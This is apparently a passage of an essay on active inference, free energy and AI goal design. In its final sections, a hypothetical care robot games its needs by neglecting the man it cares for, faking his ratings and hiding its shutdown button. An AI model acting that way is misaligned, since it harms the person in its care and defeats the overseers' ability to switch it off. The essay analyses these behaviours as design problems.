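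An agent can use free energy to decide whether to add a part to its model, because free energy penalises complexity as well as poor predictions. Suppose a forager has found food on the left on 10 days out of 20. A simple model uses one count for all days, while a larger one keeps separate counts for sunny and rainy days. If the food was on the left on 8 of 10 sunny days and 2 of 10 rainy ones, the simple model has a free energy of 15.2 nats and the larger model 12.4, so the forager should add the weather. If the food was on the left on half the days in each kind of weather, the simple model still scores 15.2 but the larger one scores 15.9, so the forager should leave the weather out.

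*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that grows a model in roughly this way as it learns simple video games from screen pixels. One part of the model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third stores patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth records what happens when objects meet. For each new piece of data, the agent checks how well its existing components predict it. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the agent creates a new component. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging pairs of similar components that describe interactions, and keeps a merger if it lowers the expected free energy.

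Mergers let the agent generalise. After losing points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can conclude that the whole bottom edge is bad. In Gold, a game where the player collects coins and avoids dogs, the agent averaged 190 points with mergers and 45 without them.

Heins and colleagues compared the agent with two reinforcement learners known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. Each played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. These are some of the average total scores:

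| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three in six games and tied for it in two. The paper says AXIOM did at least as well as the others in every game, but AXIOM came last in Drive and Cross in the paper's figures. AXIOM had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. With ten times as much play, BBF caught up in Hunt, but neither rival caught up in Gold.

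AXIOM had a higher average score in eight of the ten games when it did not seek information, although many of the differences were small. Collisions provide information at first, so the version that sought it had more of them and lost a point each time. In Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road, the version that did not seek information scored −7, the best result of any agent, because it stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions. A total score over a short period can therefore favour an agent that has hardly learned to play, and is a poor guide to how well that agent would cope later.

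#### Changing the games halfway through

Heins and colleagues also altered the games after 5,000 steps. When they turned squares into circles and triangles, AXIOM still recognised the objects and carried on. When they changed the colours, it often treated familiar objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dropped and then recovered. Setting the model to ignore colour prevented the drop in some games, but not in those where different objects, such as fruit and rocks, have the same shape. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, perhaps because it had not yet learned much that a change could disrupt.

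This tests recognition, because the bombs turned pink but the rules stayed the same. A harder test would make bombs worth catching, or give the player a new move. AXIOM can add objects, types and motions up to fixed limits, but its designers chose which properties an object can have, and each game provides between two and five actions. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these core assumptions and would like future agents to discover them.

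### Keeping only what leads back to a reward

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach to building a model from nothing. According to the free energy principle, a system that persists keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, called an attracting set. The agent in the paper therefore learned only the parts of a game that form such a set.

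The game has a board of 12 by 9 pixels. A ball bounces off a paddle to knock out rows of targets, of which only the central ones earn a reward, and the player loses points for missing the ball or touching a falling bomb. The agent learned it in stages:

1. From 10,000 frames of random play, it worked out which of its 111 inputs depended on one another.
2. It then collected states from random games that included a reward. It kept a state only if some path of 32 steps or fewer led from it to a reward or from a reward to it, and it discarded costly states.
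3. It stopped when 64 rewarding states could all be reached from one another, which took about 170 games of 100 frames.
4. It removed dead ends, which cut its model from more than 2,000 states to 986, and started choosing its own moves by planning backwards from rewards.

It then played 50 games of 200 frames without a loss, earning the maximum of 11 rewards in each. When the researchers ended the third stage at 32 rewarding states instead of 64, the agent started missing the ball after about 200 frames. They had to use trial and error to find how much training was enough.

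The method is efficient because the agent needs only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 possible transitions. But keeping so few could be a weakness if the rewards moved from the central targets to the ones at the edges, because the agent would have discarded many of the states it now needed. It can keep learning as it plays, but it keeps new transitions only if they connect with its existing set. Friston and colleagues did not change the rules after learning, so how the agent would adapt is unknown.

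They add that such an agent would probably never learn chess, because checkmate ends the game and does not lead back to anything. The agent also has no built-in notion of distance, so it cannot infer how a ball will move from one square from seeing it move from a neighbouring square.

### Finding out which rule applies

An agent that suspects its model is wrong can look for evidence that would show whether it is. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) extends expected free energy so that an agent also seeks information about which of several models is correct.

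The agent faces three coloured balls but can look at only one at a time. It has to choose a colour, and it then learns whether it was right. If the middle ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, including the true one, and treats them as equally likely.

The agent compares the candidates by Bayesian model reduction, which uses the counts the agent already has to calculate how well a simpler model would have explained the evidence. This avoids refitting each model to the data. The agent commits to a rule once the odds in its favour reach about nine million to one.

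The researchers ran 64 games with each version of the agent:

| What the agent seeks information about | Trials needed to find the rule, on average | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, the effects of its choices, and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Colours only | 28.5 | 89 |
| Nothing | About half the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

Even the best version once committed to a wrong rule after only six trials. It calculated its odds over the 81 candidates using only the evidence it had, so the odds did not guarantee that its choice was correct.

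This clearly demonstrates useful curiosity, but the agent had a lot of help. It already knew everything about the task except the rule, and the researchers had narrowed an enormous number of possible rules to 81 by assuming that the answer always matches the colour of one ball and that another ball indicates which ball that is. The agent could not have found a rule that depended on the time of day, for example.

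The rule also stayed the same throughout each game. Friston and colleagues suggest that, after choosing a rule, an agent can multiply its counts by a large number such as 512 to stop exploring. An agent that did this and never forgot would need about 500 contrary results to overturn a single entry in its model. They also mention leaving the counts low, which would keep the agent open to change.

### When the agent's needs change

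In all of these cases, the agent can judge a belief or a model by how well it predicts what happens. But if the agent revises its preferences by the same test, it may stop seeking what keeps it alive.

Suppose a forager prefers to be fed with a probability of 0.9, but food becomes so scarce that it eats on only one day in five. Its expected surprisal under its preferences is 1.86 nats per day. If it lowers its preferred probability to 0.2, its expected surprisal drops to 0.50 nats per day, even though it eats no more often. Agents that learn their preferences by counting, such as those that came to prefer grey walls, can fail in this way. High precision prevents this failure, but it also prevents the agent from revising the preference when it should.

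An agent's preferences sometimes should change. If an engineer fits a delivery robot with a motor that burns out at 70 degrees, the robot's existing preference for staying below 85 becomes dangerous. The robot could discover the new limit by crossing it, but the motor would burn out before the robot could use what it had learned. This makes the limits of survival much harder to learn than the location of food.

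A better design might give the robot a sensor for early signs of wear and a fixed preference for avoiding wear. The robot could then learn that the new motor wears quickly above 60 degrees and lower its target temperature accordingly. This design treats a change in the robot's needs as a change in how its world works, which the robot can learn by counting new observations and forgetting old ones. The robot can revise its target temperature because its preference for avoiding wear stays fixed, so the designer still has to choose that preference and a sensor that tracks wear.

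Agents already make small adjustments of this kind. One is the body-temperature agent that shifted its own set point. Another is the agent with the three balls, which was indifferent to being right until it had found the rule. In both cases the designers decided in advance how the preferences would change. (Whether the free energy principle can even describe a system whose organisation changes over its history is a separate dispute.)

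### How far these tests are from the open world

A robot in an ordinary building could face all four kinds of change in one week without being told which had occurred. If it arrives late, the cause might be a flat battery, a slower motor, a new wall or a customer who has moved. Each experiment here tests one kind of change or none. AXIOM faced new colours and shapes, the three-ball agent faced an unknown but fixed rule, and the agent with the attracting set played a game that never changed.

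Reinforcement learning has handled larger worlds for years. Deep reinforcement learners reached human level at Atari games after training on millions of images, whereas Heins and colleagues leave Atari and Minecraft for future work. Gardner and Baulin, who both work at the Active Inference Institute, acknowledge doubts in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) about whether active inference can match reinforcement learning's efficiency on complex problems. On small problems, its training times are already competitive. AXIOM took about 30 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, the same as BBF, while DreamerV3 took two and a half hours. These figures don't show how training time would grow in a world with thousands of objects.

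The gap is even wider with language-model agents, which write software, use tools and work through long tasks in settings that nobody designed for them. They can also adapt to some changes very quickly. If someone tells such an agent that the building now has a lift, it can include the lift in its next plan, because it learned from text what lifts are and how people use them. An agent like AXIOM would have to discover the lift by bumping into it, and would still have no action for calling it.

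These larger systems do not supply their own goals. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, observe that such agents still depend on outside instructions. They also describe most current systems as reactive and unreliable over long tasks. That understates what the best ones can do, but the point about goals does not depend on it.

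The active inference agents in these tests also had their goals set for them. AXIOM seeks the points that each game awards, and the agent with the attracting set was told which outcomes counted as rewards and which as penalties. Their advantages over larger systems are that they learn from little experience and that people can read parts of their models directly, but neither gives them more control over what they pursue.

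## Does the free energy principle describe a self-maintaining agent?

Designers set the goals of every simulated agent described so far, but nobody sets the goals of a bacterium. Some supporters of the free energy principle think its mathematics captures what the bacterium has and the simulations lack: an organisation that keeps itself going. If they are right, engineers could use that mathematics as a specification for a machine with needs of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues defend a careful version of this view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

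1. A system that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states.
2. A statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, separates its inside from its surroundings.
3. When both conditions hold, one can describe the inside as inferring the state of the outside.
4. If the system also selects among possible futures by their expected free energy, it regulates itself adaptively.
5. So the principle can supply a formal model of an autonomous, adaptive agent.

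Critics have attacked every step.

### Steady states and blankets

A person's body temperature stays near 37 degrees, and a fish stays in water. The free energy principle represents this kind of regularity as a non-equilibrium steady state. In a steady state, the probability of finding the system in each of its states stays the same over time, even though the system keeps moving between them. For example, if a cat sleeps 14 hours a day, the chance that it is asleep at a random moment is 58 percent this week and will still be 58 percent next week.

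The state is "non-equilibrium" if energy or matter keeps flowing through the system. Animals are like a bath with the tap running and the plug out, which can stay at one level if water enters as fast as it drains. A bath with the tap off and the plug in also stays at one level, but nothing flows through it, so it is at equilibrium.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. For example, a greenhouse has a sensor that reports whether it is hot or cold outdoors and is right 90 percent of the time. A controller inside registers the sensor's report correctly 90 percent of the time. Hot and cold weather are equally likely. If all we know is that the controller registered "hot", the probability that it is hot outdoors is 82 percent. If we know that the sensor reported "hot", the probability is 90 percent. Learning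 what the controller registered would not change that, so the sensor is a Markov blanket between the controller and the weather.

In the free energy principle, a blanket has sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. The usual example is a cell's membrane, but a blanket need not be a physical wall. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of retinal activity and eye movements, which together mediate between the visual cortex and an object in view.

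The free energy principle gets from a blanket to inference by matching states inside the blanket with states outside it. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely inside state and a most likely outside state. If each of these inside states corresponds to only one outside state, it can be treated as a best guess about the outside. Under the principle, the inside also changes in the direction that lowers variational free energy, so it looks as if it were updating that guess by Bayes' rule.

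The matching alone is weak evidence of inference. Aguilera and colleagues found that it exists in a broad class of simple systems and does not even require a Markov blanket. A shared cause can produce it without any inference. For example, a town's ice cream sales vary with a best guess about its number of sunburns, because sunshine drives both.

### Pendulums that infer each other

Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can come to swing in step, because each moves the beam slightly and the beam moves the other. Once they are synchronised, we can accurately predict the position of one from the position of the other. We can therefore describe each pendulum as having inferred the other's motion and minimised its free energy.

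Researchers have applied the same description to pebbles, so fitting it does not distinguish agents from other things. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and others accept this, so they separate the pendulums' "mere" active inference from the "adaptive" kind, in which a system selects actions by their expected free energy. An adaptive system can act for the sake of a future outcome, whereas each pendulum responds only to the other's current motion.

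Kiverstein and colleagues also suggest that an adaptive system could use changes in free energy to track how well it is doing. A rise would signal trouble and a fall would signal success. Tracking these changes resembles the sensitivity to trends that adaptivity requires.

Requiring that a system select among possible futures excludes the pendulums, but this requirement is not part of the free energy principle. It is also too weak to pick out systems that maintain themselves, since a chess program selects among futures and does not maintain itself. Falling free energy shows only that a system is getting closer to its preferences, which does not help a bacterium survive if it is drawn to a sugar it cannot use.

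Kiverstein and colleagues propose a separate account of self-maintenance based on nested Markov blankets. Each component of a system has its own blanket and a usual range of sensory states. One component enables another when its active states keep the other's sensory states within their usual range. The system is operationally closed if these enabling relations form a loop, as they do between a cell's enzymes and its membrane. They add that a component begins to break down when its sensory states become improbable.

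The mathematics does not support that last claim. An improbable state is one the system rarely visits, and it may be harmless. A pendulum held still at 40 degrees is in a very improbable state, but it will swing as before when released. The synchronised pendulums also keep each other within their usual range of motion, so they fit the nested description as well as the cell does. The cell is precarious because of its chemistry, which a modeller has to add to the model. Kiverstein and colleagues say they make their case only informally and leave the formal models to future research.

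### Can a steady state have a history?

A caterpillar, unlike an adult animal, does not keep returning to much the same states from week to week. In 2022 Di Paolo and two other cognitive scientists, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, argued that living things move among their possible states and also change which states are possible. Their examples, which Kiverstein and colleagues repeat, include the growth of embryos, metamorphosis and symbiosis. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer see an adaptive act as a small change of this kind, in which an organism heading for a loss of viability alters its own structure and so opens up courses it did not have before.

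They also object that a system in a steady state forgets its past. Suppose an animal moves between two patches of bushes and has a 10 percent chance of switching in any hour. If it starts in the left patch, the chance of finding it there is 90 percent after one hour, 55 percent after ten hours and 50.2 percent after a day. By then its position is almost no evidence of where it started. A person who learns to read in childhood, by contrast, can usually still read decades later.

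In reply, Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity occurs in transitions like these, but they think adaptive active inference can produce them. An agent that balances pursuing its preferences against exploring must tolerate temporary increases in free energy. They argue that this requires metastable dynamics, in which the parts of a system tend both to act independently and to coordinate. Such a system moves between patterns of activity without settling in any of them. They suggest that obsessive compulsive disorder shows what happens when this flexibility weakens.

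The reply deals with forgetting better than it deals with new possibilities. An agent that learns carries its history with it. Two foragers that start with the same model and eat in different patches will end up with different counts, and so with different habits. But a system can move indefinitely among patterns that its equations already allowed, whereas a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly gains an ability to fly that it didn't have before. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models of adaptive active inference with metastable dynamics.

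Treating a whole life as one long steady state, with childhood and old age as regions that the system passes through, doesn't work either. In a steady state, the probability of being an embryo would have to remain constant, but it falls to zero and stays there because nobody goes back to being one.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue in *What Drives the Brain?* that living systems become partly disorganised, which allows them to reorganise in ways that nobody could have specified beforehand. If they are right, a modeller could not list in advance all the states to which the steady state assigns probabilities. Even a program that adds parts to its own model, as AXIOM does, can add only the kinds of parts that its designers allowed for.

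### When wiring produces a blanket

A system whose set of possible states never changes may still fail to meet the free energy principle's conditions. Aguilera and colleagues tested those conditions in some of the simplest systems that could satisfy them, which follow linear equations with random noise and have weak links between their parts. They divided each system into external, sensory, active and internal states. The internal and external states could influence each other only through the sensory and active states.

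Biehl, Pollock and Kanai showed in 2021 that this wiring does not guarantee a Markov blanket, although some presentations of the principle included that assumption. According to Aguilera and colleagues, the 2021 paper gives counterexamples in which the wiring, the blanket and a further condition on the system's flows do not all occur together.

Suppose the only connection between two offices is a loudspeaker in their shared wall. It sounded a fire alarm a minute ago and is now silent, and people in both offices are walking out. Someone who knows only that the loudspeaker is silent now can still learn about one office by looking into the other, because both are responding to the same alarm. The loudspeaker's present state is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though every influence between the offices passed through the loudspeaker.

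The further condition concerns how the system moves. In a steady state, one can split its average motion into two parts:

f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(z), where ℑ(z) = −ln p(z)

Here z is the state of the whole system and ℑ(z) is its surprisal, which is like the height of a marble in a bowl. The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply. The matrix Γ gives the strength of the noise, and the term containing it moves the system downhill towards probable states, countering the noise's scattering effect. The term containing Q, called the solenoidal flow, carries the system around the bowl at a constant height. The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined can connect a system's motion with free energy only if this flow stays within each of the four groups.

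They worked out which kinds of wiring meet the two conditions when the links are weak and the noise is equal everywhere:

| Wiring | Markov blanket? | No circulation between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| General loop, with all the links the principle allows | Only for special combinations of strengths | Only for special combinations of strengths |
| One-way circle: outside, sensory, inside, active, outside | Approximately | No |
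| Chain with equal links in both directions: outside, sensory, active, inside | Approximately | Approximately |

Only the chain meets both conditions, and it makes a strange agent. Its sensory states cannot directly affect its internal states, and its active states cannot directly affect external states. Neighbouring groups of states also have to influence each other equally strongly. If a plant's light receptors worked this way, they would have to affect the sun as strongly as the sun affects them.

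This is a serious problem for step 5 of the argument, because the enactive definition of agency requires interactional asymmetry, and the systems that most easily satisfy the mathematics lack it.

### A best guess that moves the wrong way

Aguilera and colleagues found another problem, which affects even systems that meet these conditions. The derivation calculates how fast the outside changes on average when the blanket has a certain reading. It then treats this as the rate at which the best guess about the outside changes, but the two rates can be quite different.

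Let y be an outside variable and b a blanket variable, with links of equal strength in both directions and equal noise:

dy/dt = −y + 0.5b + noise

db/dt = 0.5y − b + noise

In the steady state, the best guess of y from b is half of b, so when b is 2, the best guess is 1. The average rate of change of y when b is 2 is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. But b changes at an average rate of 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −1.5, so the best guess falls at an average rate of 0.75. A description based on the average flow of y implies that the guess is not changing.

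Aguilera and colleagues obtained the same kind of result for their weakly linked systems. The symmetry that the derivation needs makes the average flow vanish, to a first approximation, while the best guess keeps moving. The average flow matches the best guess's rate of change only if the system has no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. In simulations, a variable that followed the average flow drifted like a random walk because errors from the noise accumulated, even when the noise was very low and the agent had no influence on the outside.

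Supporters of the principle had already retreated to the weaker claim that only a system's average behaviour looks like inference. Aguilera and colleagues reply that the average can be badly misleading. In one example, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. They compare the weaker claim to saying that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average. Even if that is true, it is very little help in predicting what any one organism will do next, which depends on its own history.

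### Paths instead of states

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) concedes that the derivations of Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct. He accepts that the version of the principle they examined, which concerns the probabilities of states at a single moment, is unsuitable for certain simple systems. But he conjectures that a version based on paths, or whole histories of states, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

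The mathematician Lancelot Da Costa, who had helped to develop the older version, came to a similar view. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), he writes that the proper way to define a boundary is by a Markov blanket over paths. He also recalls that when he began his doctoral work, the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations.

The change fixes the problem in the example of the two offices. Someone who knows everything the loudspeaker has played since the morning knows about the alarm, so looking into one office reveals nothing more about the other. In general, if the inside and the outside start out independent and interact only through the blanket, their histories are independent given the blanket's complete history, so the wiring does guarantee the blanket. The path version also does not need a steady state, and Da Costa's wiring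 allows influence to run one way, from the sensory states to the inside and from the active states to the outside. This removes much of the conflict with the asymmetry that agency requires.

Da Costa adds that a blanket over paths often comes with a blanket over states. Under what he calls the sparse coupling conjecture, this is true of any sufficiently complicated random system. The evidence so far consists of partial proofs and simulations, including one of a primordial soup. Aguilera and colleagues expected the reverse, because stronger and more complicated links give the inside and outside more ways to become correlated. Mathematicians can settle this disagreement by working through more systems, and the principle may fail in small linear models but succeed in large ones.

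But even if the path version is sound, it does little to show that a system maintains itself. Da Costa finds that when randomness in an organism's own motion is negligible, its most likely path minimises expected free energy. Randomness in the motion of a heavy pendulum is also negligible. If the result extends to pendulums, low expected free energy cannot distinguish adaptive active inference from mere active inference. The difference would have to lie in what happens inside the system, such as whether it compares several futures before it acts.

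The path version still needs a fixed list of variables for the period it covers. A model of a caterpillar can track its temperature throughout metamorphosis, but it can include wing angle before the wings exist only if the modeller already knows they will develop.

### Is the boundary really there?

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues argued in 2022 that supporters of the free energy principle mistake Markov blankets for real boundaries in the world. Statisticians introduced blankets as a tool for analysing models.

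Vicente Raja and others raised a more specific objection in 2021, which Kiverstein and colleagues discuss. A cell makes its membrane, but the definition of a Markov blanket does not require the inside of a system to produce the blanket, or even to affect whether there is one. In the greenhouse example, the controller did not build the sensor that forms part of its blanket.

Nave adds that organisms constantly replace their material. A water molecule, for example, can enter a cell and leave it again within an hour. To decide which variables belong to the inside, a modeller must already know what holds the cell together, and so cannot use the blanket to find this out. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that they apply blankets to a network of processes, which can stay the same while its material changes.

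Replacement of material alone does not seem to be a decisive objection. The water in a whirlpool changes every few seconds, yet a physicist can still describe the speed of the flow at each point and look for a Markov blanket among those speeds. The objection from the cell's membrane is stronger because a cell, unlike a whirlpool, makes parts that hold it together, and a blanket cannot represent this.

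*A Drive to Survive* (Nave, 2025) criticises the free energy principle's account of survival, in which a living system survives by consistently showing the same most likely pattern of activity. Nave thinks this account leaves out what matters. Her earlier thesis argues that the principle treats an organism as a machine with fixed parts and fixed rules when explaining how it stays stable, but an organism needs its parts to keep changing and would fall apart if they stopped.

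Nave argues that anyone who equates having goals with staying stable must either treat goals as only a convenient way of talking, even in people, or accept that pendulums have goals, and that neither option is attractive. Ashby largely accepted the second. In 1962 he wrote that every machine that moves to an equilibrium performs an act of selection, and that trivial cases differ from interesting ones only in the scale of events. On his view, there is nothing wrong with a principle that covers both pendulums and people. Such a principle is a problem only for those who, like Kiverstein and colleagues, think autonomy is a real property that some systems have and others lack.

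### Describing autonomy and explaining it

Kiverstein and colleagues answer objections about both the steady state and the blanket by saying that critics commit a "literalist fallacy", assuming that a real system must have exactly the properties that the equations ascribe to it. Scientists often use models that deliberately distort the world. A living system might violate the blanket condition for a while, as its inside and outside become correlated, and still conform to it over the long run. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that these temporary violations allow the agent to change its relationship with its surroundings.

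The reply is right about science in general, but an idealisation can help to explain a phenomenon only if it keeps whatever produces that phenomenon. A physicist who ignores friction can calculate quite accurately how fast a sledge will reach the bottom of an icy hill, but the same model can't explain how brakes work, because brakes work by friction.

The reply fails this test when applied to autonomy. The enactive account explains agency by a system's history, its asymmetrical relationship with its surroundings and how it produces its own parts. The steady state leaves out most of the history, the condition on circulation removes the asymmetry, and the blanket does not represent how the parts are produced. If an agent exercises its agency while temporarily violating the model, the model does not explain that agency. The path version restores the asymmetry and some of the history, but it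 still assumes the parts already exist.

The principle can still help describe autonomous systems. Once a biologist knows which processes in a cell sustain which others, she can write this down precisely in terms of Markov blankets and attracting sets, and could then calculate how far a disturbance pushes each process from its usual range. Her biological findings, rather than the principle, would explain why the cell holds together.

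Some supporters seem to want little more than this. In *The Free Energy Principle*, Ramstead (2024) defines it as a mathematical principle that describes how interacting things change over time. In *The Physics of Survival*, Ramstead compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, extended to open systems. The comparison is helpful, and it also shows how little the principle can explain about autonomy. A steam engine and a heap of scrap metal both obey the second law, so explaining why only the engine pulls a train requires looking at how its parts fit together.

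None of this counts against active inference as a way to build agents. The simulated bacterium selects actions by their expected free energy because its programmers wrote it that way, and it would do so whether or not the derivation from steady states was sound. Aguilera and colleagues similarly say that theories of the brain inspired by the principle do not depend entirely on its mathematical core, though they get much of their support from it.

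But the simulation does not maintain itself. Kiverstein and colleagues grant that a model of autonomy may lack autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The simulated bacterium has no body to maintain by exchanging matter or energy with its surroundings. Tom Froese, one of those colleagues, had argued with Shigeru Taguchi in 2019 that organisms, unlike simulated agents, exist as a result of their own activity. They concluded that simulated agents could at most act as if they had their own norms.

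### Byrnes and Leventov

Researchers who study how artificial agents might behave have also argued about whether the principle is useful to them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out his objections in the post "Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle". Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers them one by one.

Byrnes imagines a cold-blooded lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and cool spots when it is hot. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards warmth when the lizard is cold and coolness when it is hot. One could also say that the lizard implicitly predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks this description adds a lot of confusion and no benefit.

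Leventov replies that researchers have to find out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour, and that neither should be treated as the normal one. He prefers active inference because it is more general and includes some forms of reinforcement learning as special cases. This doesn't quite meet the objection, since Byrnes had stipulated which algorithm the lizard uses. Also, if active inference is general enough to describe the lizard whichever algorithm it runs, a successful description does not help researchers identify that algorithm.

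Byrnes also denies that perceiving and acting are one process. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain can see what she should have predicted, but a driver who takes a slow road doesn't find out how long the other road would have taken. The brain therefore needs different ways of learning from errors in prediction and errors in action, even if one equation covers both. Leventov answers that animals perceive in order to act, so scientists should study the combined system as well as its parts. Both could be right, but Byrnes's point matters more to someone writing the learning rules.

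Leventov supports the principle with a concrete case, an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play Pong. The experimenters used the principle to design the feedback, and he thinks the result would be hard to make sense of without it. Another possible explanation is that random stimulation after each miss kept disturbing the connections between the neurons until they happened on a pattern that returned the ball. Ashby's homeostat, which was built without the concept of free energy, found stable wirings in much the same way.

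His best argument is that researchers need a vocabulary for goals and agency that does not assume any particular design, because nobody knows how future AI systems will be built. If so, Byrnes's observation that the principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains counts in its favour. A shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare a language model with a reinforcement learner, but it would not show whether either maintains itself or has goals of its own.

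Leventov largely accepts this limit. In the path version, the history of a system's internal states encodes beliefs about what happens outside it over the same period. Those beliefs do not include goals, which he treats as beliefs about the future. He therefore concludes that the principle by itself is not a theory of agency, and he criticises much of the literature for giving too little attention to the step from the principle to active inference. He would rather treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with the extra assumptions that agents have preferences and are driven to act on them.

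He doubts that even active inference will last as a general theory of agency, because he thinks most cognitive systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. He expects it to remain useful anyway, as Newton's mechanics did after Einstein.

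## Specifying and limiting goals in AI systems that set their own

Whatever the free energy principle explains, anyone who builds an agent that forms some of its own goals faces a dilemma:

1. What an agent pursues depends on the preferences its designer gives it and on what it learns.
2. The more exactly the designer fixes the preferences, the fewer goals the agent can form for itself.
3. The more the agent forms its goals from experience, the less anyone can predict them, because nobody knows in advance what it will experience.
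4. People can correct a goal only if they notice it in time, which is harder when nobody predicted it.
5. So the designer has to give up some of the agent's freedom or some control over it.

In simulations, the most reliable agents on the three-by-three grid followed a route their designers had marked out, while agents that learned their preferences by counting came to prefer grey walls.

The third premise is the weakest. A mother may not know what her son will eat on a school trip, but she can be sure that he will look for food. A designer might similarly make an agent's behaviour predictable in outline by fixing its needs, while letting it find its own goals. Muraven (2017) proposed this in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, using human motivation as the model. People share a few basic needs, such as survival and social connection,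 and meet them in very different ways. He argued that designers would need to specify only the top-level goals, because the agent could discover the rest by exploring.

### A care robot with two needs

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man at home. Its designer treats each need as an internal variable with a preferred range, as *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) recommends. The robot's charge should stay between 40 and 90 percent, and the man's approval, which he enters on a tablet every evening, between 7 and 9 out of 10. The robot's penalty is the squared distance outside each range, with charge measured in tens of percentage points. The man's doctor wants him to walk every day, but he hates walking.

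| What the robot does | Charge | Rating | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes him for his walk | 35% | 5 | 4.25 |
| Takes him for his walk, then asks for the rating after dessert | 35% | 7 | 0.25 |
| Leaves him in his chair | 60% | 8 | 0 |
| Leaves him in his chair and enters the rating itself | 60% | 8 | 0 |

The robot best meets the two needs its designer chose by leaving the man in his chair, which is bad for his health. It might also unplug his telephone to use the socket, or discourage his daughter's visits because he gives low ratings after she leaves. Nobody programmed these goals, but each serves those two needs.

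The designer could add a third need, that the man's wristband should record 2,000 steps a day. The robot could then carry the wristband around while it vacuums. If she has a camera check that he is wearing it, the robot may find another loophole. Each fix blocks one loophole, and after enough fixes she will have written a list of permitted behaviour, which leaves the robot little to choose. Designing rewards poses the same problem, because preferences and rewards can be converted into each other.

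Fixing the robot's needs, as Muraven does, still makes the dilemma milder, but doesn't remove it. The designer knows that the robot will look for electricity and good ratings, so she knows to monitor the sockets and the tablet. She would find it much harder to know what to monitor if the robot could develop any need.

A more promising fix is to replace the rating with the man's actual condition. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describe simulated agents whose needs are linked to a partner's. In the later paper's environments that involve movement, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and the episode ends if either agent falls below −1. An agent can learn how its emotional expressions relate to its energy, then use this to estimate its partner's energy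 from the partner's expressions.

This method suits two agents of the same kind. A robot could not learn to recognise a person's stiff hip by observing its own low battery. If it judged distress by facial expression, it might also choose a sedative over a walk, because the sedative would change the person's expression faster.

### Needs that give an agent a reason to stay on

A robot that needs charge and approval may also have a reason to stop people switching it off. The usual argument that AI systems will resist shutdown also covers agents without such needs. It holds that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, so agents with very different goals will tend to preserve themselves. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respect for what people want, may outweigh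 the advantages of survival. He adds that anyone who uses the argument to predict an existential catastrophe must show that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to such a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals they might have.

Building an agent to maintain itself fills part of this gap, because self-preservation is then among its goals from the start. The essay *The Resource Frame* argues that people expect AI to have the drives of living creatures because every intelligence they have met evolved. That is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary AI system wants to survive, but it doesn't apply to a system whose designers copied the drive on purpose. Thorstad's point about competing goals still holds, since staying on can be one of a robot's goals without being its strongest.

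The strength of the robot's reason depends on how its designer scores the state of being off. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can try to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is off.

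Suppose the care robot expects a total penalty of 2 if it keeps running. The chance that somebody switches it off is 50 percent if it does nothing, 10 percent if it hides the button and 90 percent if it presses the button.

| Penalty for being off | Expected penalty if it hides the button | If it does nothing | If it presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
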